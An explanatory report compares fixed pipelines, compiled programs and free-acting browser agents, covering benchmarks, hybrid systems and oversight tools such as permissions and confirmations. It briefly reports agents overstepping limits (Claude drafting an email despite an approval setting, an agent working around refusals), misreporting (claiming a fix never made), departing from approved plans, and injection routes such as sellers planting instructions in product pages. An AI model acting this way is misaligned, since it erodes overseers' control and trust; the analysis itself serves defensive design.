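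How well free search works also depends on the model's skill. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on six sets of questions. With one fixed search before each answer, the model got 25.7% right on average. When it could decide when to search, but had no special training for this, it got 16.7%. After training on 5,300 recorded browsing runs, the same model did about 20% better than Search-R1, another model trained to search, on questions that require several facts.

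Other recent results also support free search after training. In *Workflow-R1* (2026), a model trained to build its procedure step by step answered questions better than methods that choose a workflow in advance. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues report that a single research run often takes hundreds of searches. Their training raised a small model's accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2%.

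Fixed procedures do better when developers know what kind of task to expect. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), hand-built workflows usually outperformed a ReAct agent with the same tools and cost less than half as much on average. The workflows had an advantage because developers had refined them on sample tasks, while the ReAct agent had a default prompt. A company with thousands of similar requests could refine its workflows in the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, suggests that fixed workflows may be cheaper and more reliable for simpler questions, and recommends free search when nobody can specify the path in advance.

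Open-ended research doesn't always need a free-acting agent. A program can run a loop in which a model reads the findings so far and returns the next search phrase, and code then performs the search. The pages influence every phrase and how long the loop runs, but the program can only search, so it can't make a purchase, for example. It could still leak private information if the model has access to any and includes it in a search phrase. The loop isn't enough when the answer is behind a site's own menus and filters, because the system then has to operate the page.

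### Unfamiliar sites, vague requests and other people's instructions

Tasks with predictable operations can still be a poor fit for a program if they involve too many sites. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes AssistantBench, a set of 214 time-consuming tasks that require pages from 258 websites. Since there are more sites than tasks, building an interface for each site would be worthwhile only if many users needed the same sites.

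Chow and colleagues excluded tasks with vague instructions from Baya's evaluation, so its success rate doesn't show how it would handle them. The user can often clarify a vague request before the run. For example, "my projects" could mean projects that the user created or projects assigned to the user, and asking the user one question is enough to find out which. But a user who wants a present for a jazz-loving father may not know what to ask for until they see some options, so someone has to look at what the shops sell before deciding what to do next.

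A task like "Do what this email asks" needs replanning because the steps are in the email. A free-acting agent can attempt it, but this lets the sender choose what the agent does in the user's account. Piet and colleagues warn that such tasks remain open to control-flow hijacking unless the source is trustworthy. Chow and colleagues suggest that when a program encounters a requirement it can't handle, it should return control to the user, who can then make a new request. This is slower, but the new instructions come from the user rather than the email.

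Piet and colleagues themselves list three settings in which they consider a ReAct agent better:

- websites whose structure changes frequently;
- tasks with a lot of exploration, where the author of the program would need outside information to write it;
- work that spans many websites, some of which nobody has prepared.

Chow and colleagues give the same list after building Baya. Only the exploration tasks are inherently hard to plan. The other two settings are difficult because someone has to build and maintain the interfaces, so they would matter less if websites provided good ones themselves.

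### Sorting a new task

Four questions help to decide which design suits a new task:

1. **Can someone list the operations beforehand?** If so, a program can do the task in principle. If the only unknown is what to search for next, a search loop may be enough.
2. **Is the site known?** A program needs an interface that someone has built and tested. On an unfamiliar site, a free-acting agent can start at once.
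3. **Can the user undo the action?** A free-acting agent that only looks things up can waste time or give a wrong answer, but it can't place an order. If a mistake would be permanent, there is a stronger case for fixing the operations or asking the user to approve them.
4. **Will the task recur?** The cost of writing and testing a program is easier to justify when it will run every week.

The table applies these questions to five tasks.

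| Task | Operations known? | Site known? | Can the user undo it? | Will it recur? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a weekly sales report | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes | A fixed pipeline |
| Add headphones to the cart at an unfamiliar shop | Mostly | No | Yes | Rarely | A free-acting agent that can't place orders |
| Identify headphones from a half-remembered film | Only searching and reading | No | Nothing to undo | No | A search loop, or a free-acting agent that can only read |
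| Delete a shop's negative reviews | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps | A program that lists the reviews for a person to approve |
| Do what an email asks | No | Perhaps not | Depends on the email | No | The user reads the email and makes a specific request |

Piet and colleagues annotated the task of deleting reviews as one that a program can do using a model only to interpret text. The operations are completely predictable, but if the model mistakes a sarcastic compliment for a complaint, the program deletes the wrong review. Knowing the operations in advance is therefore not enough to make a task safe to automate.

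The answers can also conflict. Suppose a user wants to cancel a phone contract on a site that nobody has built a pipeline for. The user will do this only once, which favours a free-acting agent, but may not be able to undo the cancellation. The agent could find the notice period and fill in the form, then leave the final click to the user.

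## Systems that combine a fixed path with a free agent

A developer can combine the two designs in several ways. A system can try a fixed path first and use a free-acting agent if that fails. It can also let an agent explore and save what worked as a procedure for later, or fix the stages of a task and leave the model free within each stage. Each of these systems needs some way to decide when one part hands over to the other, and the system can't be more predictable than that decision.

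### A fast path with an agent in reserve

Each of the nine programs that Wong and colleagues wrote by hand covered one task. Their system Skim, released in May 2026, extends the approach to whole sites and passes what it can't handle to an ordinary ReAct agent.

Before any request arrives, a profiling program explores the site. It finds the search forms, follows the pages of results and tests which URLs work. The profile contains URL templates, the expected form of an answer (such as a price or a title), and notes on whether the site needs a real browser or blocks bots. A small model adds advice on how to word searches. On a shopping site, for instance, including colour and material in the search helps, but including a minimum number of reviews often makes the results worse. Profiling took at most 12 seconds for about 60% of sites.

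Suppose a user asks which noise-cancelling headphones under $200 have the best rating:

1. **Match the request.** A small model chooses the template for a filtered search and fills in the search words, the price limit and the sort order. Patterns in the profile check that the site accepts these values. If no template fits well enough, the request goes straight to the agent.
2. **Fetch and extract.** Skim downloads the page, cuts it down and has a small model read out the answer.
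3. **Check the answer.** Code checks that the answer isn't empty, has the right type and lies in the expected range. A small model then compares it with the request, the address and a summary of the page.
4. **Return it or hand over.** Skim returns an accepted answer at once. After a rejection, it can try a real browser or a stronger model. If that also fails, it starts the ReAct agent from the page that the fast path reached.

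The agent receives only the page's address, not the rejected answer or the reasoning behind it. But the address can also contain a mistake. If the small model entered 2,000 cents instead of 20,000, the agent would start from a list of headphones under $20 and would have to notice that the filter was wrong.

Wong and colleagues tested Skim with three ReAct agents on more than 300 tasks from two benchmarks. It cut the median cost per task by a factor of 1.9 and the median time by 33.4%. Accuracy didn't fall. The three agents scored 37.6%, 49.6% and 45.0% alone, and 40.6%, 52.0% and 45.6% with Skim. The site profiles are essential to this result, since using the same cheap parts without such site knowledge led to the 60% drop in success described earlier.

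A failed attempt on the fast path still takes time. Suppose the fast path takes 10 seconds, the agent takes 80, and a share s of tasks finish on the fast path. If the agent always started from scratch, the average time would be

10 + 80(1 − s) seconds.

Skim finished between 12.6% and 45.3% of its tasks on the fast path. In this example, the average time would be 54 seconds at the higher rate but 80 seconds at the lower rate, the same as for the agent alone. Starting the agent from a useful page is therefore an important part of the saving. The time for a single request also becomes harder to predict, because the user waits either 10 seconds or 90.

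When the checker accepts a wrong answer, Skim returns it and the agent never runs. Wong and colleagues say they biased the checker towards rejection because a needless rejection only wastes time. But their published precision, recall and accuracy together imply that the checker accepted about 13% of wrong answers and rejected about 14% of right ones, so there is little sign of this bias.

These mistakes did little harm to Skim's overall accuracy, partly because the GPT-4o agents it was compared with got more than half of the tasks wrong. Suppose 30% of tasks finish on the fast path and 82% of those answers are right. If a better agent would have got 95% of the same tasks right, adding Skim would lower overall success by about four points, so using Skim with a better agent requires a more accurate checker.

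Skim doesn't use the fast path for tasks that change something on a site. It can repeat a failed lookup, but if the fast path had ordered the headphones and the checker had wrongly rejected the result, the agent might order a second pair. Wong and colleagues suggest that Skim could still speed up the search before a purchase, but they leave the purchase itself to the agent. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that the free agent, rather than the fixed path, handles the tasks where mistakes do the most harm.

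### Procedures learned from earlier runs

An ordinary free-acting agent keeps nothing from one task to the next. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model extract reusable routines from an agent's successful runs and add them to the agent's prompt. For example, the model might extract a routine for searching a shop from a run in which the agent bought dry cat food, leaving a blank for the product's name. Routines can also build on each other. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, and later used that routine to look up a postcode.

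The system can learn while it works. After each task, another model judges whether the run succeeded, and if it did, the system adds routines from that run to its memory. With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without handwritten site knowledge. Many WebArena tasks share a template, which could let the agent benefit from near-repetitions. On a subset with one task per template, it still completed 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for an agent without the routines.

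These routines are advice, like the static plans discussed earlier, and the model can depart from them at any step. Other systems store a procedure as code, which the model can call as a single action that runs every step before returning control to the model. People call both kinds "skills". The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists functions, written instructions and workflow graphs among the meanings of the word.

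Wang and colleagues also tried turning their routines into functions. On Mind2Web, the share of correct steps rose from 45.1% to 46.4%, but the share of whole tasks completed fell from 4.8% to 3.6%. The agent called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks. In one of their examples, a user types "New York" into a flight-booking form and the site offers a list of nearby airports. An agent following advice can read the list and choose one, but a function that fills in the whole form can fail because it doesn't read the list.

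#### Do the memories repay their tokens?

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would do better to spend the tokens those modules use on more steps. It compared a plain agent with three systems that learn as they work: Agent Workflow Memory; Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which writes Python functions; and ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons from successes and failures. The three systems could each take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15. Software also removed duplicated text from the pages the plain agent read.

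Every system attempted 655 WebArena tasks three times with each of three models. The table shows the success rate and the tokens per task, including tokens used for learning.

| System | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.8%, 74,000 | 32.7%, 90,000 | 42.1%, 96,000 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3%, 99,000 | 27.0%, 89,000 | 38.0%, 115,000 |
| ASI | 41.0%, 107,000 | 29.0%, 100,000 | 40.2%, 126,000 |
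| ReasoningBank | 39.3%, 83,000 | 24.6%, 81,000 | 37.0%, 102,000 |

The plain agent completed the most tasks with every model, and with two of the three it also used the fewest tokens. With Gemini, a plain agent reading unshortened pages averaged 41.4% even when limited to 10 steps, which matched ASI, the best of the learning systems. It used about 73,000 tokens per task, about two-thirds as many as ASI.

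Reading the stored material takes more tokens than writing it. On the shop, Agent Workflow Memory used about 6,000 tokens per task for learning, but the agent used about 64,500, compared with 48,000 for the plain 10-step agent, largely because every call to the model included the routines. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have much of the knowledge that such memories gave older ones, which would explain why the gains of 2024 have disappeared.

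The systems also stored bad procedures. On the shop with Gemini, about half of the runs that Agent Workflow Memory learned from had failed, although the judge had marked them as successful. On the forum, only 11% had failed, and Agent Workflow Memory did as well as the 15-step agent.

ASI tests a new function by having the agent use it on the same task again. But if the function breaks, the agent may still finish the task by ordinary clicking, and ASI then stores the broken function. With GPT-5.4 mini on the shop, 72% of new functions failed immediately in this test, and ASI stored more than half of those. Another stored function, for refund requests, always gives the reason "It broke after just three days of use".

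Good advice can also mislead an agent when it leaves out a condition. In one case, an agent was asked to buy the highest-rated ceiling light within a certain budget, and the stored routine was to sort the products and click the first. The agent followed it and bought the wrong light, because the routine didn't cover the budget or tied ratings. The headphones request could go wrong in the same way.

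Hajimiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems that learn during use. A company that builds a library once and uses it thousands of times can spread the cost over those uses. A memory would also help most on tasks that require information from earlier tasks, and few of the study's tasks did.

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that stored code can save many output tokens when routines recur. After every ten runs, a programming agent examined the records and revised a library of functions. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, success rose from about 67% to nearly 100%, while the agent's output tokens per task fell to about an eighth of a plain ReAct agent's. The comparison leaves out the tokens the agent reads, and the tests didn't include websites. BabyAI's six basic actions always mean the same thing, whereas a click can do something different on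 every web page. Even in these simulations, ASI's cost grew as its library did.

#### When the site changes

A stored function can break as easily as an old browser script. ASI's functions often refer to page elements by numbers that the harness assigns and that can change whenever the page reloads. The second step of a function may then press the wrong button or find nothing.

In *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), agents learned procedures on three sites and then used them on different versions of the same sites. ASI's success rate fell from 53.7% to 41.8%, and to 15.8% when pop-ups also blocked the page. Agent Workflow Memory's rate fell similarly, from 50.1% to 41.3% and then to 16.9%.

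Broken functions can't explain most of this drop. On the original sites, ASI called only 0.18 stored functions per task on average, so most runs didn't use one. The success rate of SkillWeaver, another system that writes functions, halved on the new versions, although only 2% of its function calls failed. The main comparison also doesn't include an agent without stored procedures, and in the WAREX tests, pop-ups caused trouble for ordinary agents too.

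More direct evidence comes from ASI's function calls, which failed 9.8% of the time on the original sites and 55.2% of the time when pop-ups appeared. Chen and colleagues then made the agent consider whether each proposed action was possible on the current page before choosing one. With the same library, average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%, so part of the problem was the agent choosing functions at the wrong moment.

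### Fixed stages with free choice inside

One WebChoreArena task asks for the three home-audio products with the most reviews among those that cost between $1,000 and $9,999. A ReAct agent has to find the pages, remember dozens of products and apply the price limits, all in the same run. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *WEBDART*, divide such tasks into three stages:

- **Navigation.** A free-acting agent visits every page that might contain relevant information, and the system keeps a copy of each page.
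- **Extraction.** A model selects the useful pages and turns them into records, here with each product's name, price and number of reviews.
- **Execution.** A model writes and runs a short program that filters and ranks the records. If the task also requires a change on the site, such as posting the result, a short browsing run makes it.

The order of the stages is fixed, but a router can skip any that a task doesn't need. At first, the system leaves all filtering to the last stage because it has no information about the site's controls. This is safe but slow, so at every navigation step the model checks whether to revise the plan. If it finds a price filter, for example, it can use the filter instead of visiting every page.

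One task was to count a user's posts in each forum. The original plan was to go through all the forums alphabetically, which would have taken far too long. The agent then found a profile page that listed the user's posts, and the model changed the plan to collect them from there.

With GPT-5, WebDART completed 31.2% of WebChoreArena tasks, compared with 22.4% for the best alternative in the study, Agent Workflow Memory. On the shop, WebDART scored 35.0% and the best alternative 21.3%, but on GitLab WebDART led by only 1.5 points.

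With GPT-4o, WebDART completed 15.2% of tasks using its stages without replanning, compared with 8.0% for the best alternative. Adding replanning raised its success rate on the shopping site from 18.8% to 26.5% and cut the average number of navigation steps from 32.9 to 18.2. On the other three sites, replanning added less than two percentage points, which could be chance.

The comparison doesn't show that fixed stages are better than letting an agent choose when to browse and when to calculate. Showing that would require testing against a free-acting agent that could also save records and run code at any point. Yang and colleagues also measure efficiency in navigation steps, which leaves out the model calls for extraction, a serious omission given what Hajimiri and colleagues found about hidden token use.

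On the easier WebArena tasks, WebDART scored 48.1% and the best alternative 46.6%. But Yang and colleagues turned off the division into stages for this test and used only the navigation agent, so the result doesn't show that the router can tell which tasks need the other stages.

Errors in one stage also carry over to the next, as in a fixed pipeline. If the navigation agent stops one page early, the program will correctly rank an incomplete list. The agent could also submit a form, since only its instructions limit it to collecting information.

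In *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the model also defines the subtasks. It writes them before it sees any pages and revises them as it explores. If a subtask requires a sales report that doesn't exist on the site, the model can substitute a related subtask. This gets the agent out of a dead end, but the user may get something they didn't ask for, such as a list of bestsellers instead of a report of how much each product earned.

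### The rule for handing over

Skim calls its agent when a check fails, an agent with a skill library decides when to run a stored function, and WebDART revises its plan when the model finds a better route. In each system, what happens next depends partly on how a model reads a web page, so a user can't know before the run which part of the system will handle the task.

Skim as a whole is a free-acting agent by the earlier test of what page content may change, even though many of its runs never reach the ReAct loop. A page that fails the check can start the agent, which can do anything its browser allows. An attacker could use this to bypass the fixed path. For example, a seller could fill product titles with text that makes extraction fail, so that the agent opens the same page and reads instructions the seller has put there.

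The agent also receives a harder mix of tasks than it would on its own. Wong and colleagues report that Skim falls back more often on sites with heavy scripting, bot detection or content that requires looking at images, which can also cause trouble for an agent. An overall success rate can hide how often the agent fails. Suppose a fixed path handles 90% of requests and gets 98% of them right, while the agent handles the other 10% and gets 60% right. The system succeeds on 94.2% of requests, but the agent causes more than two-thirds of the failures. A developer who tests only common requests would rarely see the agent run.

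*Agentic Compilation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for handing control to a model. A fixed program runs until a step can't find its element. A model then reads the current page and supplies a new locator, but it can't change the sequence of steps. Content on the page therefore can't lead the model to add a step, though the new locator might still point to the wrong button. The rule also limits what the system can repair. The paper lists unexpected pop-ups among the problems that call for the model, but closing a pop-up usually takes an extra click, which a new locator can't provide.

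Jiang and colleagues suggest handing control to the agent in stages. Each typed operation would first try to handle routine problems, such as expired sessions, small changes to the page and brief pop-ups. If it couldn't, it would return a structured description of the failure, and the agent could replan or choose another typed operation. The agent could also go back to clicking through the site, but this would lose most of the typed operations' predictability.

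A developer can also restrict the agent that takes over. If the agent's browser blocks orders, as in the earlier example, the agent can't make a wrong purchase when the headphones program fails.

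## What each design lets an overseer check

The overseer of a web agent can be its user, its developer, a company's administrator or software that one of them set up. An overseer can check a run before it starts, while it is happening or after it ends. A pipeline or compiled program exists in full before any page opens, so the overseer can do much of the checking before the run, without time pressure. A free-acting agent has no such program, so the overseer has to do most of the checking during the run.

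### Reading a program before it runs

The compiled headphones program can search for products, look up a product's options and add an item to the cart. Simple software can list these operations by scanning the program, and can reject any program that breaks a rule such as "never place an order". The interpreter runs only what is in the program, so the result holds whatever the shop's pages contain. Piet and colleagues point out that nobody can audit a ReAct agent this way. Their design also bans commands that turn text into new code during a run, because they could add operations that the scan missed.

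An overseer could also set more detailed rules, such as requiring a program to ask the user before submitting a form and to submit it only once. Piet and colleagues list automatic checks against security policies as future research, so this advantage is still partly theoretical. The check also depends on how much detail the interface exposes. If a shop's interface has a single "checkout" operation that chooses the delivery method and payment card by itself, those choices won't appear in the program.

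*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that technical users can judge the raw text of a command, but other users typically can't. Even programmers can struggle, because a short command may hide much of what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. In one case, the request showed only a routine-looking command to run a setup script, and by approving it the user authorised all the code inside the script.

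A plain-language summary might work better, such as "This run can search the shop and put one item in your cart. It can't place an order." Ordinary code could write this from the contracts in a typed interface, so the user wouldn't have to trust a model's description. But the summary would cover only what the program can do, not how well it does it, so the user wouldn't learn from it that the program ignores the number of reviews behind a rating.

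A correct program can also act on manipulated data. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, a user wants all forum posts that recommend a single book. Someone writes a post that mentions many books but makes one look like the only recommendation, and the program includes the post. Reviewing the program could not have caught this, since the post might not have existed when the program was reviewed. The harm here is one wrong entry in a list, but if the task were to delete negative reviews, a similar trick could get the wrong review deleted. So an overseer who has approved a program still has a reason to check the values it is about to use.

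### Approving a free agent's plan

Some free-acting agents also let an overseer approve a plan in advance. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that in the older version of the browser side panel, Claude starts by presenting a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. After the user approves, Claude works independently but asks again before certain sensitive actions or before departing from the plan. The newer side panel doesn't present a plan.

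Software can easily enforce the list of websites, because the browser always has the address of the page it is opening. The approach is much harder to enforce, because no simple rule can determine whether a particular click belongs to a plan such as "compare prices and choose the best pair". The user has approved only a description, and Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their own plans.

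People seem to take plans more seriously than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming tool reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A programmer may reject a plan just because they dislike its approach, however, so the higher rate doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous plan.

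### What current browser agents ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both make browser agents that pause for the user, but at different points. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and keeps working when the user's computer is off. The table compares this browser with Claude in Chrome.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site | Asks by default; the user can have ChatGPT check addresses instead, or allow every site | Depends on the mode; a company's administrators can restrict it to approved sites |
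| Buying something | Asks for confirmation | Not allowed |
| Submitting a form | Asks if the action could be hard to reverse or create a commitment | Asks before entering potentially sensitive information |
| Deleting emails or files permanently | Asks if the action could be hard to reverse | Not allowed |

ChatGPT can find an appointment at the motor-vehicle office and prepare the booking, but it should ask the user before confirming. Permission to use a site doesn't cover such actions. When a site needs a login, the user types the password into a separate form that the model can't read.

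Claude in Chrome has three modes. In the newer side panel's manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, the default there, a safety check reviews each action and Claude asks only when needed. The third mode skips all approvals. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* adds that Claude asks before opening financial sites.

Neither company has a separate rule for forms. The false police tip described earlier contained no card number or password, so a rule about sensitive information might not have stopped it. OpenAI's rule would cover the tip if the model classified it as a real-world commitment.

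OpenAI has a stricter procedure for payments. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 13 November 2026) announced a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet is available first to US subscribers of the Pro plan, through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more of the process over time.

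According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the same safety checks and confirmation requirements apply when an agent uses a website's typed tools instead of clicking. For agents that companies set up for their staff, any action that can change data requires human approval under OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, unless the agent's author changes this default.

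### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

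An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so letting either the testers or the check block a command would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users would. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could reject three times as many dangerous commands and still approve most of them.

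Plain descriptions of everyday actions, such as "buy a $25 lounge pass", are easier to understand than commands in a programming tool. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave such descriptions to 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

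The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | Share of excessive actions approved when asked | Share of excessive actions blocked overall |
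|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 40% | 60% |
| Model decides which actions need approval | 46% | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 67% | 40% |

Not all of these approvals were careless. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. The users also had no real money or privacy at stake.

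In the second group, the model sent all seven excessive actions to users for approval, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Users approved almost half of the excessive actions, so flagging such actions doesn't ensure that users will reject them.

The third group, who set their own rules, chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and so postponed most decisions until the run. Their approval rate was high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no further requests about it. Even with those automatic refusals included, this group blocked the fewest excessive actions, and it isn't clear why. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

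Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software workers often approve repeated requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, not because they have come to trust the agent. Some users avoid the requests instead. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Pipelines have this problem too, because a confirmation step in a program can become routine. But a pipeline's developer can require confirmation only where it matters. The headphones program might not need any, since it can't spend money. A free-acting agent that can do anything in the browser needs confirmation more often to give the same protection.

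### Limits and instructions

"Don't buy anything" can be a sentence in the model's prompt, a rule that a second model checks, or a block built into the browser. Only the browser block works regardless of what any model decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 enforced their limits with ordinary software or by asking the user each time. The others relied on AI checks, enforcement by someone else, or the agent's own compliance.

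Users can't always tell whether a limit is fixed or whether a model decides when it applies. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. A technical record showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval, and when they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The setting looked fixed, but a model could decide when to apply it. Creating a draft does little harm, and the product may have changed since. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, they found no way to set browser permissions.

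Anthropic's guide for Chrome also leaves unclear how its prohibitions are enforced. It lists actions that Claude may never take, "regardless of permissions", including making purchases and following instructions found in emails or web pages. But nothing automatically checks Claude's actions when users skip all approvals, which suggests that at least some of the prohibitions then depend on the model's training or instructions. The ban on following instructions is harder to enforce with software than the ban on purchases, because a browser can block a shop by its address but no simple rule can recognise every instruction in an email.

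Software limits can also contain mistakes. Yan built a program in which a model sorted tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend", and ordinary code then applied the user's rules. The code applied every rule correctly, but the model put some tools in the wrong category, so a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%.

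A limit also has to cover the right quantity. In simulated payments, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that one kind of attack always succeeded when the system only checked payments individually, and never when it also limited their total. A user who gives an agent a $200 limit should therefore find out whether it applies to each purchase or to the whole run.

The most useful limits reduce both risk and the number of permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer requests in Claude Code when commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. On the web, the equivalent would be an account that can read pages and add items to a cart but can't place orders.

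### Stopping

Refusing one action doesn't stop a free-acting agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended boundary. Claude Code handles such cases by going back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

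ChatGPT's users can stop a cloud-browser task or take control of the browser. But an agent that works while its user is asleep may finish before anyone thinks to stop it, so making the agent wait for confirmation gives better protection than a stop button.

A pipeline's developer can choose in advance where the program stops, for example after filling in a form but before submitting it. Piet and colleagues suggest three safe responses when a compiled program fails. The program can stop and report the error. A model can rewrite the program using only an error code and the user's clarification. Or, if the user explicitly agrees, a free-acting agent can take over, provided it only reads pages or gets confirmation for each change.

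### After the run

A pipeline's log can be short because the program itself shows which steps were possible. The log needs only the program's version, the values it used and the site's responses. For a free-acting agent, the reviewer needs the whole trajectory, including what was on the page before each click. The model's explanations can help, but they may be wrong, as with the bill whose date Claude reported correctly but never fixed.

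Some products keep only part of this record. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the withdrawn agent mode, states that screenshots and browsing history stayed with a conversation until the user deleted it. But the logs that companies could use to check employees' conversations left out individual agent actions, so an administrator could see that an employee had given the agent a task but not which buttons the agent had pressed. For the newer site tools, ChatGPT lists its activity by website and names the tools it used.

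To investigate an error, a developer will often want to repeat the run. A pipeline that uses no model will give the same result if it receives the same responses from the site, so the developer needs to save those responses. Repeating the run on the live site may not reproduce the error if the site has changed, and could repeat an action such as placing an order. A free-acting agent can take a different path even on a saved copy of the site, and the copy may not include the pages on that path.

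Repeatability also affects how many runs an error spoils. Suppose a service submits 200 applications a day. If a pipeline puts the wrong date in every application, one test run with a careful look at the result is enough to find the fault, and one correction removes it. A free-acting agent might instead do something odd in one run out of a thousand. The chance that this never happens in 100 test runs is

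0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The developer would need about 3,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. After changing the prompt, the developer would need thousands more to find out whether the change had helped.

But the pipeline can do much more damage before anyone finds the fault. In three weeks, it would submit 4,200 wrong applications, while the agent would make about four odd ones. A pipeline therefore needs frequent checks, such as the daily test described earlier. With a free-acting agent, the greater concern is the harm a single act can do, and testing may never reveal that act. The false police tip was a single message that went unnoticed for nearly twelve weeks.

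### Submitting a form to a city office

Suppose Nadia has moved house and wants a resident's parking permit. The city's online form asks for her name, address, car registration and start date, and she must declare that her answers are true. Her city account still has her old address, which the form fills in automatically. The city has just added a question about whether her employer owns the car.

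A relocation company that handles many such permits might have a fixed pipeline for this form. The pipeline's developer can test everything up to the last step while blocking the request that would submit the application. The program can catch the old address by comparing the address on the form with the one Nadia gave the company.

If the new question has no default answer, the city's site rejects the form and the program stops. Nadia's permit is late, but nobody has made a false statement. If the default is "no", the program may submit the form without anyone noticing the question, and every client with a company car would then make the same false declaration. Once someone spots the problem, the company can search its logs for the affected applications and correct them all.

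**A compiled program.** Here a model writes a program for Nadia's request, using an interface that someone has already built for the city's site:

```
application = {name, new_address, registration, start_date}
if permit_already_requested(registration): stop
if user_approves(application):
    receipt = submit_permit(application)
    save(receipt)
```

Before the run, software can confirm that the program submits at most one application and always asks before doing so. Without the second line, a repaired program might apply again after a connection that failed once the city had received the form.

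If the interface is older than the new question, the submission may fail, and rewriting the program won't help. Chow and colleagues explain that their system can correct how a program uses an operation but can't add one that the interface lacks. Someone has to update the interface, and few cities have enough users of such programs to make that worthwhile.

A free-acting agent can use the city's form without any preparation. It can notice the new question and ask Nadia about the car, which neither program could do unless someone had foreseen the question. But it might also guess the answer, or miss the old address because that field is already filled in.

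The last safeguard is the confirmation, which is only as good as the information in it. The prompt "Ready to submit your permit application. Continue?" gives Nadia no information about the address, and clicking "Submit" looks the same whether the form is right or wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

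A safer approach would be to have ordinary software hold the outgoing request and show Nadia every answer in it, including those the agent didn't enter. This would work with all three designs. The developer of the pipeline or the compiled program already knows which request submits the form, but with a free-acting agent on an unfamiliar site, the software has to work it out. ClawBench, which blocks such requests during tests, relied on a person to identify the right one for each task. Without that preparation, the software would have to hold every request that might change something, and Nadia would soon be approving harmless requests out of habit.

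### Fixed programs or monitored agents?

Piet and colleagues propose making compiled programs the default. The strongest argument for this is that an overseer can be sure no page can add a step to the program, even if the attacker is clever or the user is tired.

Developers of commercial agents have mostly chosen instead to give capable agents broad access and add permissions, confirmations and automatic checks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before the agents act. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic checks would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

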